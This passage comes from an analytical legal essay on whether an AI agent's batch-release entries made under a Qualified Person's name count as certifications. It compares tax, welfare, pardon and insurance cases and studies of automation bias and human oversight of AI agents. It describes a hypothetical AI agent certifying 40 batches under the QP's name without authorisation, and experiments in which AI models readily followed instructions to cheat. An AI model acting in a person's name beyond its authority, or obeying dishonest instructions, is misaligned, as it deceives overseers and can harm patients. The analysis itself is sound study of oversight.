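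Reviewing afterwards is safer in a factory than in a pharmacy, because the batch can stay in quarantine until the QP has looked at it. But a bad batch can reach thousands of patients, while a prescription mistake usually harms one. By the same rule of thumb, the factory would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a mistake to be fairly confident that the system wrongly releases fewer than one batch in 1,000. At 40 batches a week, that takes nearly a year and a half, and the factory might have to start again if the vendor changed the model.

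With such a system, the factory could lawfully release the 39 sound batches in 12 minutes without anyone claiming that a person had read the records. The batch with the unresolved deviation would go to the QP. If the system released it anyway, the law should treat the release as void, because otherwise the factory could ship a batch that the system had no authority to release.

All 40 of the AI agent's entries in the example are invalid on the fifth view, as they are on the strict one, because no one had tested the agent for batch release or authorised it to certify, and it made the entries under the QP's name.

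## Is it a decision if no person made it?

The 40 entries in the hypothetical factory's register carry a QP's name, but no QP decided to certify anything. On the attribution view the entries are still certifications, while on the strict view they have no effect. No court seems to have settled which view applies to a private professional. But governments have issued computer-generated decisions in officials' names for decades, and judges have sometimes had to determine whether anyone had made a decision.

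### A tax letter that nobody read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest. The official handling the request, Mr Celantano, talked to Pintarich on the phone and agreed to a lump-sum payment. Celantano meant the payment to cover only the tax, and planned to consider the interest later. Pintarich may well have understood that it would settle the whole debt.

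Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and describing this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out and could never explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In May 2016 the ATO decided to waive only a very small part of the interest.

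Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, so it couldn't decide again (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018). The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him, two judges to one, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion, and Celantano had not reached one. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much, so he hadn't considered it. The majority took their test from a 1999 refugee case in which the tribunal member had certainly made up his mind, and the dispute was whether he could still change it.

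They accepted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters. They thought the situation was too unusual to worry about, and added that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter in this way.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether Celantano was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without checking for the typist's mistakes, Kerr thought the ATO would have been bound by it, and he saw no difference here. A court order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr would still have let people ignore some documents, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher. He also doubted that cases like this one would stay rare, since computers already made many government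 decisions in bulk, and he suspected that the human mental process was becoming "an artefact of the past".

Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*). A writer for The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, complained that asking whether a decision had been made was "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system".

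*Pintarich* is narrower than it looks. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. The ATO chose not to argue that the letter was a legally flawed decision that it could make again. Pintarich argued too late that the letter and his payment had formed a contract, and that the ATO was bound by estoppel, a doctrine that can hold someone to a statement another person has relied on. A taxpayer who raised these arguments at the start might be able to hold the ATO to the bargain even if nobody had made a decision.

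On the majority's test, none of the 40 batches is certified. The dissent is harder to apply. The QP had authority to certify, and an inspector reading the register would see 40 ordinary certifications. But the QP didn't mean to make any entry, whereas Celantano did mean to send a letter about the debt.

The two cases also differ in whom the requirement of a mental process protects. In the tax case, it let the ATO escape the consequences of its own template letter, at the expense of a man who had borrowed money because of it. For the batches, it protects patients from a certificate that nobody thought about. Someone could therefore agree with Kerr about the tax letter and still hold that the certifications are void.

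### Deeming a computer's decision to be a person's

Australian statutes can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by naming a person in advance. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts the federal government's bills, advises departments that a computer system needs express authority from legislation to make decisions under it. The note says the bill must also name, by title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The usual wording is that the system's decision is "taken to be made" by, for example, the head of the department, even though she hasn't seen the case. The clause treats the decision as hers so that people know whom to challenge.

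Such a clause has limits, as a case from Australia shows. Job seekers there who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks can lose their income support. Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse had to cancel the payment after the third failure in the final penalty stage. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that the official could spare, for instance, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the department did not change its process, because it believed that the amendment only reflected existing practice. Officials continued to record failures, and the computer continued to cancel payments as soon as they did.

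The computer cancelled 964 people's support this way before the department's secretary stopped it in July 2024. The law treated the computer's decisions as the secretary's own, but the Ombudsman still found the cancellations unlawful because nobody had considered whether to use the new discretion. So a clause of this kind can settle whose decision it is without meeting another clause's requirement for judgment. If EU law treated an AI agent's entry as the QP's certification but still required her to take deviations into account, the entry alone would not meet that requirement.

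General reform has been slow. In 2023 a royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. That framework still doesn't exist, according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who introduced her own bill in September. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgments. A news article on Chaney's website (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own framework.

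Australia has the reverse of the QP's problem in aged care, where software overrules a qualified person's judgment. Assessors visit older people, but a digital tool classifies their needs, and the assessors can't replace its result even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review since the tool's introduction. It also describes a bill, passed only by the Senate at that point, under which the tool would "support, not replace" the assessors' professional judgement. In October the Ombudsman found the administration of the system unreasonable, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*,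 reported that some of the most severe automated penalties for job seekers would resume in late October.

### The minister who never saw the file

British law has long accepted that a minister can make a decision she knows nothing about. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the government had requisitioned a food company's factory during the war. The company objected that an official had made the decision, although the regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The Court of Appeal held that a responsible official's decision is the minister's own. The official isn't a delegate, because in law the minister acts through the department and answers to Parliament for what it does. Lord Greene also gave a practical reason, quoted by Illingworth (2020) in *Medieval institutions*: "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case."

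The argument for extending *Carltona* to computers is that ministers already answer for systems they don't understand, and that a department which chooses and tests its software controls it about as well as it controls thousands of junior staff. But under *Carltona*, the decision passed from one human mind to another. The official was assumed to be senior enough for the task, to think about the case, and to be at risk of losing his post over it. If software decides instead, there may be no mind behind the decision, even though the minister is still responsible to Parliament. Some academic lawyers would extend the principle only partway, depending on how serious the decision is.

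Parliament has sometimes settled this question by statute. Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make the minister's benefit decisions and issue certificates if one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating it. The Act's drafters evidently didn't want to rely on *Carltona* alone. Outside such statutes, the position is unclear. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is examining whether public bodies need new legislation. The Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions.

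Even for human officials, *Carltona* has exceptions. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. A junior minister signed the order, as the rules allowed, but in *R v Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court held that only the Secretary of State could decide to make it, and he hadn't considered the case. The detention was therefore unlawful, and the court quashed Adams's 1975 convictions for trying to escape from it. Illingworth argues that the ruling left *Carltona* "dangerously uncertain", because officials can't easily tell which decisions a minister must now make in person, and that the doctrine also risks becoming irrelevant as governments adopt AI.

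A QP can't use *Carltona* to adopt an AI agent's decision, because she has no department that the law treats as herself and she isn't answerable to Parliament. Lord Greene's practical reason doesn't help her much either, since she can already delegate the checks.

### The President's mechanical signature

*Adams* distinguished signing from deciding, as the US Justice Department had 15 years earlier. Under the Constitution, a President who approves a bill "shall sign it". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concluded that he may tell a subordinate to put his signature on it, for example with an autopen, a machine that copies a signature in ink. The lawyers relied on what "sign" meant when the Constitution was written. An English court had held in 1701 that if a man authorises someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, "it is the same as if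 he had done it himself". But the lawyers emphasised that they were not suggesting the President could delegate the decision to approve the bill.

Barack Obama relied on the 2005 opinion to use this method for a bill in 2011 while he was abroad, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?* noted at the time. So a President can do what the patent office forbids a lawyer to do. If the same rule applied to batch certificates, the QP who had read 39 records and told an AI agent to enter her approval would have certified 39 batches, while the QP who asked for a list would still have certified none.

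The autopen has been at the center of a bitter political dispute since 2025. On 2 December 2025, President Trump declared that pardons signed with an autopen under Joe Biden had no legal effect. Trump's supporters have made separate complaints that a machine signed the pardons and that Biden's staff made the decisions.

The objection that a machine signed a pardon is weak, because the law doesn't require a pardon to be signed. Constitutional scholars told PolitiFact that the Constitution requires a signature for a bill but not for a pardon, and that they saw no restriction on using an autopen. The Express Tribune cites a 2024 federal appeals ruling that a pardon needn't be in writing.

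The complaint about the staff would be serious if true, because the 2005 opinion leaves the decision with the President. But The New York Sun's *Trump Declares All Biden Documents Signed With Autopen To Be Null* (2025) reports that a critical House committee report produced no direct evidence of unauthorised use. The Daily Signal's *What’s Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?* quotes the committee as saying that the records were too poor to verify proper use, and that an email recording a verbal decision doesn't prove that Biden made it.

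Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision, but for some large groups he had approved criteria and left his staff to identify who met them. He had in effect chosen the people if anyone applying the criteria to the prison files would have got the same names, but some of the decisions look like the staff's if they had to weigh each prisoner's case. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, describes emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret some of the grants. Instructing an AI agent to certify every batch without a deviation raises the same question of who decided, because someone has to judge what counts as a deviation.

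No court had ruled on the pardons by June 2026. Green (2026) argues in the column *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* that they are void, but concedes that nothing had changed since Trump's declaration and that nobody had been re-arrested. The government could force a ruling by prosecuting someone who was pardoned, but PolitiFact (2025) expects precedent to favour the defendant. American courts usually presume that officials acted properly until someone shows otherwise, so the missing records would probably hurt the government more than the defendant.

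### A score that counted as the decision

In the cases so far, the software or the staff acted instead of the named person. Often a human does act, but only approves what a computer has worked out. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses this for decisions about people, giving them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

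The obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have a person take the final step. The EU's Court of Justice ruled out one version of this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because the bank made the decision.

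The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have rights only against the bank, when only the agency could explain the score.

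Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, counted it among the existing legal limits on automated government. A 2025 Act relaxed the British version and defined a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still counts as solely automated.

Neither version covers batch certification, which is a decision about tablets, though they could cover an AI system's refusal to renew a patient's prescription. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* is still a problem for certifiers who rely on software. If a QP certifies every batch that an AI agent passes and holds back every batch that it flags, the agent has settled the outcome, whoever signs the certificate. EU medicines rules allow a lot of reliance of this kind, so the certificates would probably still be valid. Similarly, a bank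 that breaks Article 22 may face a fine and a claim for compensation, but no provision of the GDPR makes its refusal void.

### Italy reserves judgments for judges

Italy has written the strict view into a statute. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing a ruling. Courts may use AI to organise their work and for minor administrative tasks.

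The same law leaves medical decisions to doctors. It also allows members of the intellectual professions, such as lawyers and engineers, to use AI only in a supporting role. Their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell their clients which systems they use. Few other statutes deal directly with private professionals and AI.

The rule doesn't specify what happens if someone breaks it. If an Italian judge signed a judgment written by AI, the losing party would have to appeal on ordinary grounds, such as inadequate reasoning, and might find it hard to win if the reasoning was good. An engineer's client would have a similar problem if the engineer signed AI-made drawings that were sound. When the law reserves a decision to a person and she doesn't make it herself, a court still has to work out whether the act is valid.

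### Who loses when the act falls

A legal act can be void (it never had any effect), voidable (it binds people until a court sets it aside), or valid, with the authorities punishing whoever broke the rules. Adams's detention order turned out to be void. In *Pintarich*, Kerr observed that many legally defective government decisions keep their practical effect until someone goes to court, which makes them voidable in practice. Breaches of Article 22 and careless court filings under the American Rule 11 mostly lead to penalties.

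The labels matter less than who relied on the act. Undoing an act usually helps a person who lost something by it, but hurts a person who benefited from it, and often others as well. The job seekers wanted the cancellations undone, and were harmed because they stayed in place for more than two years. Pintarich, however, owed interest that he thought was gone, and Kerr pointed out that Pintarich's bank might have lent money it would otherwise have refused. Business owners lost trademark filings because other people had entered the signatures. A pardoned prisoner could be sent back to prison because of an argument about White House emails.

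Declaring a batch certificate void takes away the factory's permission to sell the batch, which is fair because the factory could have prevented the mistake. But a pharmacist who has already sold the tablets did nothing wrong, and a patient halfway through a course may be worse off if they can't finish it.

Legislators can protect such people without pretending that anyone made the decision. Under English law, if the man conducting a Church of England wedding turns out not to be a priest, that makes the marriage void only if the couple knew. The couple still have to say the vows themselves, because the law protects them from a defect they couldn't see and doesn't replace their own decision to marry.

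### What would settle it for a QP

The EU medicines Directive requires the QP to "certify in a register" that each batch complies. The Court of Justice would have to rule on whether an entry made under her genuine login but without her decision counts as her certification. The question could reach the Court if a factory recalled sound batches, its insurer refused to pay, arguing that they were validly certified, and the national court referred the case. The batches would have to be sound, because a court could decide a case about contaminated tablets on the contamination alone. For American engineers, state courts or legislatures would have to settle the question, and their answers could differ.

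Legislation would be quicker and could also deal with the consequences. Member states will soon rewrite their medicines laws to implement the new EU Directive, but a rule that applied everywhere would have to come from the EU. The legislation would need to state that an entry is a certification only if the QP decided to certify that batch, and that she can't make up for a missing decision by approving the entry afterwards without assessing the batch. It should also protect wholesalers and pharmacists who relied on the register in good faith, and let inspectors choose between a recall and a late assessment for medicine that has already left the factory.

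The Australian wording, under which a system's decision is "taken to be made" by a named person, would be a poor model for releasing medicines. A department head can change the system and can expect questions in Parliament about it. A QP may have no power to change the system and no similar forum in which to answer for it, yet the clause would treat her as having made 40 certifications that she first heard about from an inspector. If legislators want software to release medicines, they would do better to name the manufacturer, on the model of Britain's law on self-driving cars.

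## Does a signature show that a person checked?

An inspector who opens a batch record can see that the QP signed it, but not what she did beforehand. The middle view lets a professional delegate work only if she examines it, so it depends on her signature showing that she did. Records of mass signing, and experiments in which researchers planted mistakes, suggest that a signature is weak evidence of checking unless somebody tests whether signers actually check.

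### A minute per affidavit

In many American states, a lender must go to court to repossess a house. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the facts. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is about one a minute in an ordinary working month. He hadn't checked much of what he swore to, and notaries falsely certified that he had signed in front of them.

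Newspapers called this "robo-signing", although people did the signing, usually with a pen. At DocX, a firm that processed mortgage documents, employees signed one another's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison for a scheme involving more than a million documents.

GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. A judge in Maine withdrew a foreclosure judgment that rested on one of Stephan's affidavits. The state's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but upheld the judge's refusal to hold the lender in contempt. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement, which also covered other abuses, prohibited pay schemes that rewarded haste and required the servicers to test samples of their affidavits.

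Most of the homeowners had probably missed payments, so many of the affidavits would have been right about the main point. That may be why the practice lasted so long. If nearly all the documents are correct, someone who signs them without reading will seldom make a mistake that anyone notices.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. A computer system called PxDx compared each diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files.

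One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. A Cigna medical director signed a letter denying payment on the grounds that the test wasn't medically necessary. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

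Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He defended the system by arguing that a proper review could cost more than the test.

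Patients sued Cigna, whose insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its medical directors did decide. The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. California law also reserves denials based on medical necessity for qualified health professionals, and the judge thought that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

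In this preliminary ruling, the judge had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. Three of the six patients couldn't pursue their complaints about the algorithm, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx hadn't handled their claims and they had no evidence that it had. The case is still a long way from trial. In August, the parties proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) to argue until March 2027 about whether it can proceed as a class action.

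The ruling weakens the position of anyone who relies on a bare click, but it doesn't set a minimum time for a decision. A QP who certified 39 batches in 12 minutes would spend about 18 seconds on each, 15 times as long as the Cigna doctors, and still wouldn't have time to read a record. Her position would still be better than theirs, because Annex 16 lets her rely on other people's checks if she has good grounds to, whereas Cigna's plans, as the judge read them, reserved the decision itself for the medical director.

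### More than 2,300 cases with invented material

Court filings are an unusually clear test of whether a signer checked, because anyone can look up a citation. If a cited case doesn't exist, the signer almost certainly didn't look it up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline doesn't show that lawyers have started to check more carefully.

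Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They also sign their filings, but they aren't professionals whose signatures are supposed to guarantee anything. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October, of which 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers had risen from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

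The database can't show how often lawyers sign without checking. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't track all fake citations. It includes a case only if a court discussed the AI use in more than a passing way, so it omits any invented citation that nobody noticed. It also includes decisions that ended in a warning. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", which is reasonable given the millions of documents that courts receive. But a citation to a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is much harder to spot than an invented one, and the database would count it only if a court blamed AI for it.

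### An error that no single signature could catch

A signature can fail even when the signer isn't careless. In Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online account of the AI tool that never rated a packaging site's deviations as high-risk, the quality team looked at each classification before approving it. He says the tool also presented some questions to the person reporting the deviation and drafted the corrective action, so each approval came with a sensible-looking file.

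The mistake appeared only in months of results because a small number of deviations can easily include no high-risk ones. Suppose that 5% of deviations at a typical site are high-risk. A site with 20 deviations then has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of having none, so an empty high-risk column would be weak evidence of a mistake. With 100 deviations the chance is about 0.6%, and somebody should investigate. Even a conscientious reviewer never sees that column if she approves one classification at a time.

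### Doctors who received wrong advice

Records from practice rarely show how many errors a reviewer could have caught, but experiments can because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wanted to. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis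 was right 90.5% of the time with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the loss in the three cases with flawed advice was nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial suggests that a short course and plenty of time aren't sufficient protection. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, about 40 times the 18 seconds per batch in the 40-batch example. The trial doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it, because both groups had access to AI. Its cases were also fictitious, half the advice in the second group was wrong, and nobody had to sign a prescription or risk losing a licence.

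A study of skin specialists had more favourable results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so reviewing the AI system's advice helped nearly five times as often as it hurt.

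In 48 cases, the AI system was wrong and the physician had started out right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a source did. These numbers are small, and since Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, the most confusing questions may also have had the most convincing sources. But a QP could easily face the same problem, because "no open deviations, see page 47" is more persuasive than "no open deviations", even if page 47 is about something else.

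These physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI system's. A QP normally lacks this advantage, and one who starts from the AI agent's list has no earlier opinion to defend.

The largest effects come from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

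The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. In practice errors are usually rarer, which probably makes the reviewer's job harder, because people who hardly ever find anything look less carefully. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

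### People who oversee AI agents

The doctors were judging an answer, while someone who oversees an AI agent has to judge a piece of work, often with a long record of the steps behind it. The evidence on overseeing agents is newer and less precise, but it suggests the same conclusion.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code, and some of the code contained defects that produced no error message. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they didn't run the one test that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A signature after such a review would be sincere, but an inspector couldn't use the signer's confidence to judge how good the review was.

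*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested whether a better display would help people catch an AI agent's errors. In the first of three studies, people missed small but important errors in the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

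Neither study tested licensed professionals on work they would have to answer for. Someone with a career at stake might check more carefully, which is one of the main arguments for having a QP. Stephan and the Cigna doctors also had professional reasons to be careful, but their employers had organised the work so that careful checking was almost impossible.

### Does delegation make people less honest?

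A signer can also suspect that something is wrong and prefer not to find out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. About 95% were honest when they reported their own rolls. That fell to about 75% when they had to write a rule for the machine ("if I roll a 2, report a 6"), and to about 50% when they chose example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were honest. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether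 to delegate, had almost the same results.

This is probably because a vague instruction lets people benefit from a lie without telling one. A factory manager might well tell an AI agent to clear the backlog by Friday, even if he would never write "certify the batch with the deviation".

The 15% figure needs some caution, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The stakes were also only a few cents, and no one could get hurt. People normally instruct today's AI agents in words, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people giving written instructions asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. Participants rated about a quarter of their own instructions as dishonest, a share similar to that in the rule-writing condition.

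About half the human helpers refused when told to cheat on every roll, even though they would earn more by complying, but the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions made the models cheat less, and worked best when they named the particular task. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current ones may refuse more often.

This is the best experimental argument for making the named person sign personally. A QP who must enter "I hereby certify" herself is in a similar position to the people who reported their own rolls, nearly all of whom were honest. So a signature may do more to discourage lying than to ensure attention. It would have little effect on the QP in the 40-batch example, who did not intend to deceive anyone.

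### How many bad batches get through?

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read 75 words in 18 seconds, the time available for each batch. If a batch record has 100 pages, that is less than a fifth of a second per page. If a proper review takes half an hour, 40 reviews take 20 hours, so a QP with one morning has to rely on somebody or something else.

How much her signature adds depends on what she catches after the AI agent has finished. Suppose the factory makes 2,000 batches a year, and one in 40 has a deviation that should prevent release, as in the example. That makes 50 bad batches. The number released is

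50 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*),

where *a* is the share of bad batches that the AI agent catches and *q* is the share of the remaining ones that the QP catches. The rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

| Who reviews the batches | AI agent catches | QP catches | Bad batches released per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| QP alone, reading every record | – | 80% | 10 |
| AI agent alone | 90% | – | 5 |
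| AI agent, then an attentive QP | 90% | 80% of the rest | 1 |
| AI agent, then a QP who mostly trusts it | 90% | 20% of the rest | 4 |
| AI agent, then a QP who opens nothing | 90% | 0% | 5 |

The paperwork would look identical in the last three rows. The attentive QP and the one who opens nothing have signed the same certificates, but patients are five times safer with the attentive one.

Even the QP who opens nothing releases fewer bad batches than the one who works alone. Supporters of an authorised system could fairly argue from this that if the AI agent is that good, lawmakers could authorise it and stop pretending that the QP checks. But the conclusion depends on the 90%, which the factory would have to measure.

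The 80% in the third row is probably optimistic. The AI agent would flag 45 bad batches and pass the other 1,955, of which five are bad. The QP would therefore be looking for one bad batch in 391, a far lower rate than in any of the experiments. Those five might also be the hardest to spot, if whatever misled the AI agent misleads her as well.

### Remedies

There is poor evidence for one popular remedy, which is to have the AI system explain its advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Making verification easy might therefore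 help more, for instance with a link to the exact page of the batch record, although people can misread a source too, as the example of the skin specialists shows.

A very short review time is good evidence that nobody checked. A minimum time is simple to enforce and would have stopped both the Cigna doctors and the 12-minute certifications. But a long review time is only weak evidence that somebody checked, because a timer measures how long a record stayed open on the screen. The QP could open it and answer her emails. Even people who spend the time on the work can miss errors, as the physicians in Pakistan did with 12.5 minutes per case.

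Sampling, in which a second person re-examines some of the work after the first has signed it, is a good way to expose habits. If a colleague had pulled 50 of Stephan's affidavits and asked what he had verified, the colleague would have discovered the practice in an afternoon. Rare mistakes are harder to find this way. If four bad batches a year get past the QP, a random 10% sample has about a 34% chance of including at least one of them, and the second reviewer still has to recognise it. For systematic errors like the classifier's, the factory needs to compare all the results by site, product and month, which takes little effort because a computer can do it.

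Planted errors let the factory measure how often a reviewer catches problems, which it can only guess at with the other remedies. Someone inserts a record with a known problem and sees whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do this to the staff who watch the X-ray screens, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Planted errors also give the reviewer something to find often enough to keep looking, and there is some evidence that this helps. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

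If a QP catches 16 out of 20 planted deviations, her true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 95%. With 60 tests, the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way. At one test a week, 60 tests would take more than a year, so a factory might combine the results of several QPs. The factory also has to make sure that a planted record can never release a real batch, and that if a QP certifies one, the false certification doesn't stay in the official register.

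The last remedy is to monitor the reviewer, as draft Annex 22 would require where a firm relies on an operator instead of fully testing the model. The effect depends on what the firm monitors. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled and, according to ProPublica, how fast they had cleared them. A factory that tracks batches certified per hour would also encourage reviewers to hurry. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they skipped checking AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That suggests monitoring would help, though the paper wasn't a trial of monitoring.

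Planting errors and monitoring the catch rate seems the most promising approach. The factory should separately count how often the QP catches what the AI agent missed and how often she wrongly holds back a sound batch, because a QP who rejected every batch would have a perfect score on the first measure.

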